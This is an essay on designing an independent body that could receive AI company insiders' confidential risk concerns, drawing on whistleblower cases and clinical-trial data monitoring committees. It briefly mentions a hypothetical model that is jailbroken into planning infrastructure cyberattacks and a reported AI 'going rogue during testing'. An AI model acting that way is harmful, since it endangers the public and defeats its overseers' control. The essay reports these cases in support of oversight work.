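# Designing an independent body to receive confidential AI risk concerns

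## Why would people inside AI companies need an outside body to tell?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Their employees test what new models can do and see the results before the public does. Some of these employees have come to think that what they see at work is dangerous. Since 2024, a number of them have asked for an independent organisation that they could tell in confidence, without losing their jobs or being sued. Such an organisation is a recipient body. Its users would be insiders, meaning current and former employees, contractors and advisers who know things the public does not. They would bring it concerns, meaning reports of a possible serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

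In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from AI company staff, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that the companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. At the time, the companies had only weak duties to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often the only people able to spot a model's risks are those who helped to create it. Mandatory testing and audits would narrow this gap in knowledge, but probably not close it. Securities trading is far better understood and far more heavily regulated than AI, yet the US Securities and Exchange Commission has still awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

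### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower law mostly protects employees who report that their employer has broken the law. It forbids the employer to retaliate, for example by firing them, suing them or taking away their equity. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in June 2025, the most important protection for staff at the leading AI companies was California's general whistleblower statute, which covered only reports of legal violations.

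They give a hypothetical case to show what this leaves out. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors. A routine internal test then shows that, with some jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and it misdescribes the test results in public. Nobody can say with confidence whether the company has broken the law, though after a disaster an enterprising prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits. Because of that uncertainty, an employee who takes the test results to a government agency may have no legal remedy if the company fires them.

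If anything, the example makes existing law look better than it is, because the false public statements are the part most likely to be illegal. If the company said nothing about the test, the danger would be the same and the employee's legal position would be worse.

Waiting for the law to catch up would also take too long for an insider worried about a model due for release next month. Bullock and Arnold give the example of the file-sharing service Napster, founded in 1999, whose successors operated in legal doubt until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2005.

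US law has long protected some workers who report danger itself. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger, and railroad workers when they report hazardous safety conditions. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would extend the federal employees' standard to AI companies, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of critical risks. Bullock and Arnold read the federal bill as protecting disclosures to government officials or inside the company, but probably not to the media or watchdog groups. A private recipient body would closely resemble a watchdog group, so unless a statute or contract named it, an insider could report to it in good faith and still have no protection.

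### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can silence people whom the law leaves free to speak. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold point out that the terms would have indefinitely barred a former employee from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of facts already public. A ban on criticism based on public facts does not seem to protect any trade secret.

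Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned that April, after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than people. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) reproduces his statement. OpenAI asked him to sign the paperwork, and he understood from it and from his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. After much thought, he and his wife decided that his freedom to speak later was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and would not sign, and the company accepted his decision.

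OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Mowshowitz objected that not intending to enforce a clause does not revoke it. Bullock and Arnold add that the promise did not change the law that had let OpenAI propose such terms, so any other AI company could write similar ones. A court might well throw out a suit against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk being sued.

Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of general AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

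### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and twelve others published their open letter on 4 June 2024. Time counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among the thirteen; the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed by name, said he had nothing to warn about at the time. He wanted the right to warn in place because he believed any company trying to build advanced AI has to prove itself worthy of public trust.

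The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
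3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with any of these recipients or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle depends on the second. Hilton and colleagues accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists, but wrote that until then employees should remain free to go to the public. In effect, they proposed that staff give up going straight to the press in exchange for a confidential channel that works.

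Almost everything then depends on the word "adequate", which the signatories did not define. Boards and regulators already exist, but the independent organisation does not, and the signatories described it in only seven words. They did not say who would sit on it, who would pay for it, or what it would do with a concern it believed.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views within days. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

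*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, though not fake. He also argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a race would force it to cut corners later. Gizmodo noted that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. In his post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that executives soften their words for the press and express fear in private.

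Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, promptly agreed with him in public. While still employed there, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. So people can voice a general fear, even an extreme one, while working at an AI company.

David Robinson's case is closer to the problem a recipient body would have to solve. On 3 October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its preparedness framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, and that advanced AI now needs the kind of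 care taken in nuclear power and aviation. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he pointed to the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. It also told Reuters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

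A reader of this exchange cannot tell who is right. Someone who oversaw twelve safety reports presumably knows a good deal about how the company reached its conclusions, but much of that is likely to be confidential and doesn't belong in a magazine essay. When the accusation is general, the company can respond with assurances that don't address specifics.

Robinson and Coxon both left before they spoke out. Employees who stay and have something specific to report face a harder choice. That autumn, they could also read reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information (relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

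### The case against a new body

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the 2024 letter was a serious mistake, according to a reply quoted by Mowshowitz. He argued that disclosing a leading AI company's confidential information can itself be dangerous, and that the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit. He also thought it would upset a valuable understanding, in which company leaders had long let staff talk openly about AI catastrophe on the one condition that they not share secrets. He would have been satisfied with a narrower request to let staff discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

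Most of this is an argument against publication and applies much less to a body that keeps secrets. An insider who can take a specific worry to such a body has less reason to take it to a journalist. Achiam's narrower request also fails in the cyberattack example, where the concern consists entirely of the confidential test result. But even a confidential body carries some risk. Each additional person who holds a secret makes a leak more likely, and Bullock and Arnold themselves warn that overly broad protection could help disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. A company that distrusts the body may also stop sharing information with its safety staff. These risks are a reason to keep the body small and its secrecy rules strict.

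If Leopold Aschenbrenner's account is even roughly right, an employee could lose his job for taking a concern to the board, which weakens another objection, that boards and regulators already do the work of an outside body. Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and he wrote a memo on what he saw as the company's weak defences against espionage. By his account, he shared it with the board after a major security incident and received an official warning for doing so. He says he was later fired, and that the company told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information. This is only his side, though Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not answered it more than a week later.

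Regulators are a better alternative, and anyone proposing a new body should have to explain why a government office would not be enough. Bullock and Arnold doubt that agencies can keep pace with AI development, but agencies can hire experts, which weakens this argument. A harder problem is that regulators enforce rules, so they may be able to do little about a danger that breaks none. Governments also have their own interests. In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) noted that the Trump administration was keen for American companies to beat Chinese ones in the AI race. An insider who worries that the race is too fast may hesitate to report that concern to the government. The 2024 signatories asked for an independent organisation in addition to boards and regulators.

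One objection is that public warning may work better than confidential reporting. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, by Huamani's account, and within a month he was testifying before the New York City Council, as AFP's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reported. A confidential report might reach only five people. Kokotajlo's experience supports this objection. He wrote that OpenAI changed course on its exit agreements only under public pressure.

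But anyone can read a contract clause and see what is wrong with it, which isn't true of a technical test result. The Fortune reporter who covered Coxon's post complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Publicizing some dangers would also add to the harm. An insider who announced that a released model can attack power grids would be informing attackers too. The objection does show that the body must be able to do more than receive concerns and file them away. A body that couldn't would be worse than none, and AI companies might be happy to fund it, because it would absorb warnings that might otherwise have become public.

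### A model from clinical trials

Medicine has long used small outside groups to review sensitive information in confidence. In a clinical trial, a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, reviews the interim data, meaning the results that accumulate during the trial. Its members can see whether patients on one treatment are dying faster than patients on the other, which the doctors treating those patients usually cannot. The committee advises the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, on whether to continue. Its members keep what they see confidential and normally have no power beyond giving advice. A body that receives AI risk concerns would be similar enough to make the comparison worth examining, although a committee receives data on a schedule and this body would have to wait for someone to risk coming forward.

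Anyone building the organisation that the 2024 signatories did not design has to settle its composition (who sits on it, and who appoints and pays them), its powers (what it may see, and what it may do when a company rejects its advice) and its protection against capture. A body is captured when it comes to serve those it should check, or any other interest it depends on. These questions are hard to settle separately because the people best able to judge a concern about a frontier model have often worked for the companies that build such models, and a body that sees confidential material only with a company's consent may lose its access the first time it uses its powers.

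## How does a data monitoring committee work, and who sees the secret data?

In most large drug trials, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a placebo, a dummy pill that looks identical. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which. This is called blinding. Unblinded data are results that show which treatment each group received. The data monitoring committee looks at the unblinded data during the trial so that the drug's maker and the doctors enrolling patients can stay blind.

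### Why the people running a trial should not see its results

Estimates of a treatment's effect are unstable early in a trial, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Anyone who checks them repeatedly has a substantial chance of seeing an apparent benefit from a drug that does nothing. A doctor who saw the drug ahead after a few months might refuse to enrol more patients who could end up on placebo, and patients already in the trial might drop out. The trial might then be too damaged to show whether the early lead was a fluke.

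A sponsor that knew the results could also adjust the trial to suit them. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) quotes the FDA's earlier warning that such knowledge "can bias the outcome of the study by inappropriately influencing its continuing conduct".

But it would be indefensible for nobody to look at the data while a trial is running. In *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, the biostatistician Susan Ellenberg (2012) imagines a trial that ends with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other. The difference would have been visible far earlier, and stopping the trial then would have prevented many of the deaths.

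### The Greenberg Report

Ellenberg describes how, in the first randomised trials, the investigators, the funder or a steering committee appointed by the funder watched the results as they came in. They had no agreed numerical criteria for stopping a trial, and the accumulating data were often widely known.

In May 1967 a group of experts chaired by the statistician Bernard Greenberg sent a report to the National Advisory Heart Council, which advised the US government on heart research. The Greenberg Report, as it became known, covered how to organise and review large cooperative trials. It recommended that senior scientists who were not contributing patients to a trial should review its progress and advise on whether it should continue. The FDA dates the first such committees to the early 1960s, but the report set out the basic idea of outside experts who advise on a trial without running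 it. It circulated for two decades before a journal published it in 1988.

Drug companies adopted the committees in the 1990s, mostly for trials in which patients were at risk of death or serious illness, and their use has since spread to many other kinds of trial. US regulations require one only for emergency trials in which researchers may enrol patients without their consent. Otherwise the FDA strongly recommends a committee wherever patients risk death or serious harm, but leaves the decision to the sponsor. The committees therefore spread largely without a legal mandate, although companies seeking drug approval have an obvious reason to follow the regulator's advice.

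### One review from start to finish

A committee begins with a written charter, which sets the rules for its membership, meetings and access to data. It also lists the questions the committee is to answer, the recommendations it may make, who may attend each part of a meeting, and how members can be removed or the committee disbanded. Either the sponsor or the committee drafts the charter, and the other agrees to it. The FDA wants it in place before anyone analyses interim data, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Otherwise, people who already know the results could shape the rules around them. For the same reason, the FDA says a committee should not help redesign a trial once it has seen unblinded data.

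The sponsor, the steering committee or both appoint the members. Most are clinicians who specialise in the disease or know how trials work. The FDA recommends including at least one biostatistician and suggests considering a medical ethicist for trials with unusually high risks. The LIGHT trial, which tested a weight-loss drug in 8,910 patients, had a six-member committee chaired by the biostatistician Thomas Fleming.

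Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also considers people known to hold strong views on the treatment usually unsuitable, because they may be unable to interpret the data objectively. The charter should set out how the sponsor will check for both kinds of conflict, and what happens if a member also sits on the committee for a rival product.

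The FDA leaves the size of a quorum to each committee's charter, but asks that the definition take account of which scientific disciplines are present. A charter could, for example, bar five cardiologists from making decisions without the statistician. For a body judging AI risks, a rule like this would probably matter more than the total number of members.

Committees' duties also vary considerably. *Effects of midazolam on postoperative delirium in elderly patients undergoing spinal surgery* (Sheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial of a sedative in 692 patients at a single Chinese hospital. Halfway through recruitment, a committee member inspects the sealed envelopes that determine which patients get the drug. The committee also settles disagreements between the two people who enter the data. The FDA advises against giving committee members a similar duty, deciding whether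 a patient's outcome counts, because they can see who received which treatment.

Before each meeting, an independent statistician or group from outside the sponsor's team prepares the unblinded report, but does not sit on the committee or vote. The committee has its own statistician, who votes and can question the analysis. Some reports label the treatment groups only as A and B. The FDA advises treating these reports as unblinded, because a reader who learns that group B has twice as many side effects can often guess which group is on the drug.

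The meeting has two parts. The sponsor and the steering committee can join the open session, which covers matters such as how fast patients are enrolling, how many have dropped out and whether the data are complete. This lets the monitoring committee question the people who know the trial best without revealing the confidential results to them. The sponsor and steering committee then leave, and the independent statistician presents the results by treatment group in the closed session. The monitoring committee compares deaths and serious side effects, and also looks at whether the drug is working, because it cannot judge a harm without knowing what benefit might outweigh it. It checks the results against any stopping boundaries, which are thresholds set in advance for considering an early end to the trial. Each session has its own minutes, so that the sponsor can read only those from the open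 session.

Finally, the data monitoring committee (DMC) sends the sponsor a recommendation, usually to continue the trial. The FDA says the report can then be as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." The sponsor can't tell from this sentence whether the drug is slightly ahead, slightly behind or level. If the committee recommends a change, it should explain why as clearly as it can, but share only the data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision. The FDA suggests that the sponsor limit who sees those data while it decides, because it may reject the recommendation and continue the trial.

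The regular schedule helps to keep the data secret, because a meeting held every six months doesn't suggest that anything has gone wrong. If a body for AI insiders met only when someone had reported a danger, a company that learned of the meeting would know that one of its staff had made a report.

### Who should prepare the unblinded report?

Whoever prepares the report sees everything the committee sees, and sees it first. Traditionally this was the trial's main statistician, who also helped to design and manage the trial. Ellenberg gives an example of the problem this can cause. A sponsor is testing whether a drug improves heart failure when another study reports that the same drug, or a related one, greatly prolongs life but does little for heart failure. The sponsor then considers making survival its main measure of success. If the statistician involved in that decision already knows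 that patients on the drug are surviving at a much higher rate, critics can ask whether the statistician would have quietly discouraged the change had the results been worse. They could therefore doubt the final result even if the statistician did nothing wrong.

The FDA's 2006 guidance recommended using two statisticians, one to work with the trial team and another to analyse the interim data for the committee. By 2012 most industry trials and some government ones did this. The main objection is that an outside statistician may know the trial less well, and may therefore explain the data badly or fail to see what the committee needs. Some statisticians preferred to have the trial's own statistician do the analysis and, only if a change of design came up, to bring in a colleague who had not seen the data.

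Ellenberg called the question controversial, but thought it was being settled in favour of keeping interim results from the people who make day-to-day decisions. She added that both statisticians must know the trial well. This seems right. The alternative saves the cost of a second statistician in trials that never change, but it requires someone to work beside the trial team for years without revealing anything about the results. It also protects the trial only when people recognise that they are changing it.

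The same trade-off applies to AI. The person who can best interpret a worrying internal test often works with the people who ran it. If the body receiving concerns relied on the company's staff to prepare its evidence, it would get a well-informed account but could not tell what they had left out.

### The FDA's guidance and its present status

The 2006 guidance is still the FDA's settled position. The agency published a draft replacement in February 2024, but it is neither final nor in force, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, a guide from the clinical research company Advarra. Neither the 2006 guidance nor the draft binds sponsors. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation unless the agency cites a specific law or regulation.

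The FDA asks in the draft for the charter to give more detail on confidentiality. A charter should explain who will prepare the unblinded analyses, how the sponsor, doctors and patients will remain blind, and how the committee will communicate with outsiders without revealing comparative results. It should also name anyone besides the committee and the independent statistician who will have access to interim data. The committee, or the group that prepares its reports, should keep the meeting records, and the FDA may ask for copies.

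The agency also notes that some sponsors now use one committee for a series of trials of a product. This arrangement is closer to what AI would need, because the same few companies release one model after another, and a new committee for each model would have to learn everything again.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds many trials, has had its own monitoring policy since 1998. In November 2026 it was seeking public comment on a revision, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*.

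### How the LIGHT trial lost its secret

Orexigen Therapeutics developed Contrave, a weight-loss pill that combined two existing drugs, naltrexone and bupropion. In trials, it slightly raised patients' blood pressure and heart rate. Two other obesity drugs had left the market after evidence that they harmed the heart, so the FDA withheld approval and asked for a trial of Contrave's heart safety.

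In the LIGHT trial, Steven Nissen and colleagues measured the drug's safety with a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths occur in the two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means they occur at twice the rate on the drug. The trial had two stages. The FDA could approve the drug if the results after a quarter of the expected events ruled out a doubling of risk. The trial would then continue until 378 events had occurred, to rule out an increase of 40%. The idea of approving drugs on early results from such trials came from Nissen, who chaired LIGHT, and Fleming, who chaired its monitoring committee, according to NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015).

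This design needed an exception to the usual secrecy because Orexigen could not apply for approval without the first-stage results. The company, the steering committee and the monitoring committee agreed on a data access plan. A small team at the company would see the results, prepare the application and then have no further role in the trial. The company's business leaders and the academics running the trial would not see the results, and the FDA promised to keep them confidential.

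The monitoring committee released the data to Orexigen in November 2013. The results were much better than approval required. The hazard ratio was 0.59, which looked like a 41% cut in risk.

On 10 September 2014 the FDA approved the drug. It also announced that far more people had learned the results than the application required. NEJM put the number at over 100, inside and outside the company. According to Fierce Pharma's *Unauthorized Release of Data Compromised Integrity of Study*, the FDA concluded that Orexigen had broken the data access agreement by sharing the results with a wide group of its own staff, as well as outside business partners. The agency said that LIGHT could no longer answer the second-stage question and that the company would have to run a new trial, though it encouraged Orexigen to finish LIGHT.

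On 3 March 2015 the results became public through a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and a patent that claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk. BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015) reported that Orexigen's shares rose 32%. Nissen said that the release was "strictly forbidden" and that neither the monitoring committee nor the trial's executive committee had approved it.

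The analysis at half the planned events was completed the same day, by coincidence or not, and most of the benefit had disappeared. The figures in the table are cumulative.

| Analysis | Events on placebo | Events on the drug | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.90) |
| 50% of planned events | 102 | 90 | 0.88 (99.7% interval 0.57 to 1.34) |
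| End of trial, about 64% | 124 | 119 | 0.95 (99.7% interval 0.65 to 1.38) |

Subtracting the first row from the last gives 65 events on placebo and 84 on the drug after the first analysis. Nissen told NEJM that no one could be certain whether the early lead was due to chance or whether the drug did harm with long use. The cardiovascular deaths at the first analysis do point to chance. There were 19 on placebo and five on the drug, but Nissen and colleagues found that nearly all of this difference came from patients who had stopped taking their pills, whom the drug was unlikely to have protected.

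The executive committee decided unanimously that the trial could not be completed as intended, and on 12 May 2015 it recommended stopping. The sponsors agreed. The committee also wanted to publish the 50% results, because patients were taking the drug in the mistaken belief that it protected their hearts. After six weeks of negotiation, the companies announced the end of the trial without those results, so the trial's leaders published them in their own press release.

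The first analysis ruled out a doubling of risk, but the second-stage question of whether the drug raised risk by 40% went unanswered. Nissen and colleagues expected a new trial to take at least three or four years, and Orexigen kept its approval in the meantime. Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official, thought that in such cases the agency should delay approval at least until a replacement trial is under way. AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study* also quotes a warning from Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty that repeated breaches might force the FDA to require full safety studies before approving any drug.

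Nobody accused the monitoring committee or its statisticians of leaking anything. The results leaked at the only point where the data access plan let them reach a company that could profit from them. The plan was a promise, and once the committee had handed over the results, it could not get them back or punish the company for sharing them.

LIGHT is also an argument against absolute secrecy. Once the misleading early figure was public, withholding the later one would have left patients worse informed than if neither had been released. A recipient body could face the same problem if an AI company published only the reassuring part of a test result and the body had seen the rest. It would need a rule, agreed in advance, on whether it could correct the record.

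### Who holds the data, who judges them and who acts

A well-run trial divides the work among three parties. The independent statistician holds the unblinded data and has no vote. The committee judges the data but can't change the trial. The sponsor decides what to do, and normally knows only what the committee chooses to tell it. Almost everyone else stays blind, including the steering committee, the patients and their doctors, and the specialists who decide whether a patient had a heart attack. Even the ethics board that approved the trial generally sees only results that combine the treatment groups.

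The division is less strict in some government trials, where the sponsor's staff have sat in on the closed sessions. Where the sponsor doesn't see the data, the committee's advice is hard to dismiss. The sponsor may reject a recommendation to stop the trial, but it cannot easily claim to interpret the evidence differently without having seen it.

An AI company that tests its own models holds the results, judges them and decides whether to release the models. An outside body could take over part of the judging, but the company would still know the results of its own tests. The outside body's advice would therefore lack the advantage that a monitoring committee gets from being the only one to have seen the data.

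## When does a committee recommend stopping a trial?

Most committee meetings end with a recommendation to continue the trial. Committees usually recommend stopping because the treatment is harming patients, because it clearly works, or because the trial no longer has a realistic chance of answering its question, which statisticians call futility.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives a Brazilian example of stopping for benefit. Researchers planned to enrol 690 stroke patients and to remove the blood clot mechanically in half of them. When 174 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up, the treated group was so much less disabled that the result crossed a threshold set in advance. The researchers stopped enrolling on the advice of the monitoring and steering committees. Continuing would have meant withholding an effective treatment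 from half of the new patients.

A committee can judge futility by conditional power, the chance that the trial will end with a statistically significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. Ciolino and colleagues say the usual cut-off is 10 to 20%. They describe a trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke, which stopped after 1,151 of its 1,400 planned patients. About 20.5% of the intensively treated patients did well, against 21.6% of the other patients. Stopping saved money and spared further patients a pointless treatment, though a shorter trial reveals less about secondary outcomes.

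Numerical thresholds for harm are harder to set in advance. The protocol for an Australian trial of a blood-sampling device, *Efficacy of a needle-free blood collection device (PIVO Pro)*, has numerical criteria for benefit and futility at a single planned analysis. Its only criterion for harm is "unreasonable harm", but the committee can act on that at any review.

### Why repeated looks mislead

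Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large no more than 5% of the time. A single test of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each further test during the trial raises the overall chance of one.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the risk of a false positive when a trial's data are tested repeatedly at the 5% level. The risk is 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 25% with twenty. If testing continued forever, a "significant" difference would be certain to appear eventually. Five separate tests would carry a risk of about 23%, but the risk in a trial is lower because each test includes the patients from earlier tests.

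Few researchers at the time allowed for this. Pocock reported a survey of 40 cancer trials, in which 33 investigators had analysed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

A simulation by Ciolino and colleagues shows how such an alarm arises. They compared two treatments that each worked in 30% of patients. After 143 patients in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other had 29, a difference that was just significant at the 5% level. It had not been significant after 142 patients in each group. At the end of the simulated trial, the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were much larger, so it was well within the range expected by chance.

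### Stopping boundaries

Statisticians deal with the problem by raising the threshold for each look. They usually express the threshold as a z-score, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce). Chance alone produces a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 in 5% of cases.

SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a lecture from a University of Washington course, gives the thresholds for five evenly spaced looks at the data under the two best-known schemes. Both schemes keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

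| Look | No adjustment | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's threshold is the same at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming threshold is 4.56 divided by the square root of the look number, so it starts high and falls. At the first look, a drug with no effect has about a five in a million chance of crossing it in either direction. A high threshold suits that stage, when there are few data and clinic staff may still be misunderstanding the protocol.

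Pocock's scheme, which he later recommended against, makes it easier to stop a trial early but raises the threshold at the final analysis from roughly 2 to 2.41. The trial therefore has to enrol more patients to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. In one of SISCER's examples, a trial that would need 165 patients per group without interim looks needs 168 with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds and 195 with Pocock's.

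The choice of boundary can determine what people conclude from a trial. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock discussed in 1978, tumours shrank in 34% of patients on two drugs and 53% of patients on three. The final z-score was about 2.06, which fell short of Pocock's threshold but would have passed the O'Brien-Fleming threshold. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. Researchers who saw the data before choosing a boundary could therefore choose the one that gave the conclusion they wanted.

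Both schemes assume that the looks are evenly spaced and that their number is known in advance. In practice, committees have to schedule meetings around members' availability and late data. Alpha spending, a method Gordon Lan and David DeMets published in 1983, allows for this by treating the 5% risk of a false alarm as a budget. Before the trial, the statisticians decide how much of the budget can be used by the time any given share of the expected data has arrived. Whenever the committee meets, the statisticians calculate how much has become available since the last look and set the threshold to use exactly that amount.

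Suppose a trial is due to end after 200 deaths, and its statisticians choose a budget that mimics O'Brien-Fleming. If the first look comes at the 58th death, the threshold is 4.00. If the second comes at the 110th, the threshold is 2.81, and at the end it is 1.97. The committee can add an unplanned look without exceeding the budget, as long as the results did not prompt it.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

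Some people have extra heartbeats after surviving a heart attack, and in the 1980s doctors knew that these patients were much more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively. Regulators had approved both for serious rhythm disorders, and doctors increasingly gave them to patients with few or no symptoms. Most doctors believed the drugs must be saving lives, although no trial had shown it. Some thought it unethical to give such patients a placebo, which made it hard to recruit for a trial.

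The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored one anyway. Doctors tried the drugs, including a third called moricizine, on each patient until one suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo. The investigators were so sure the drugs would help that they planned to test only for benefit, and at a lenient significance level. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the committee changed this at its first meeting, in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled. It tightened the test for benefit and recommended an equally strict advisory boundary for harm, though its members did not expect to need it.

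In January 1988, before there were any results, the committee decided to review them with the treatment groups identified only by code. The members hoped this would keep them objective, and agreed that they could break the code if they had to. In September they saw that 3 of 576 patients on "Drug X" had died suddenly, against 19 of 571 on "Drug Y". These 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number they expected by the end of the trial. According to SISCER, the members agreed not to stop the trial, whichever group was on placebo. They left the code unbroken and planned to meet again in six months.

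Drug Y was the active treatment. The z-score was 3.43 in the harmful direction, above the 3.22 threshold that the committee's plan would have set. But waiting was not clearly a mistake, because clinics had been slow to report deaths. DeMets and Friedman calculate that complete records would have shown 22 deaths against 10, which would not have crossed the threshold. If the committee had stopped the trial in September, the missing reports would later have weakened its evidence.

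The coding is harder to defend. SISCER argues that members who don't know which group is which fall back on their preconceptions, which is what coding is meant to prevent. Coding also prevents a committee from applying different standards to harm and benefit, since members can't tell which they are looking at.

The trial's coordinating centre kept its own monthly count, and in late January 1989 it warned the institute that the gap had widened. On 2 March the committee learned by telephone which group was on the drugs. It did not stop the trial that day, but asked staff to verify the treatment codes and search every clinic for unreported deaths.

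When the members met on 16 April, the result had held. There had been 48 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests, 35 of them in patients on the drugs. The z-score was 3.22, above the threshold of 2.97. The score was slightly lower than in September but was based on more than twice as many events. They also considered whether something other than the drugs could explain the difference. Tests of the pills found no labelling errors, and the two groups had been similar at the start. The harm appeared across different kinds of patient and in deaths from all causes.

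Nearly all of the harm came from encainide and flecainide. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among 730 patients on these two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, so the drugs multiplied the risk of death by about two and a half. The committee recommended dropping both and told the institute the same day. The investigators heard the next day. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden were told immediately, and the public soon afterwards, because many people outside the trial were taking the drugs.

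Moricizine stayed in the trial because few patients had taken it and the results slightly favoured it. But the committee had noticed that everyone was on active treatment during the initial phase, when doctors were finding a drug that worked, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths in those weeks. In the redesigned trial, some patients also took a placebo in that phase. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and three on placebo had died suddenly in the first two weeks, and the committee ended the trial.

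### The Coronary Drug Project

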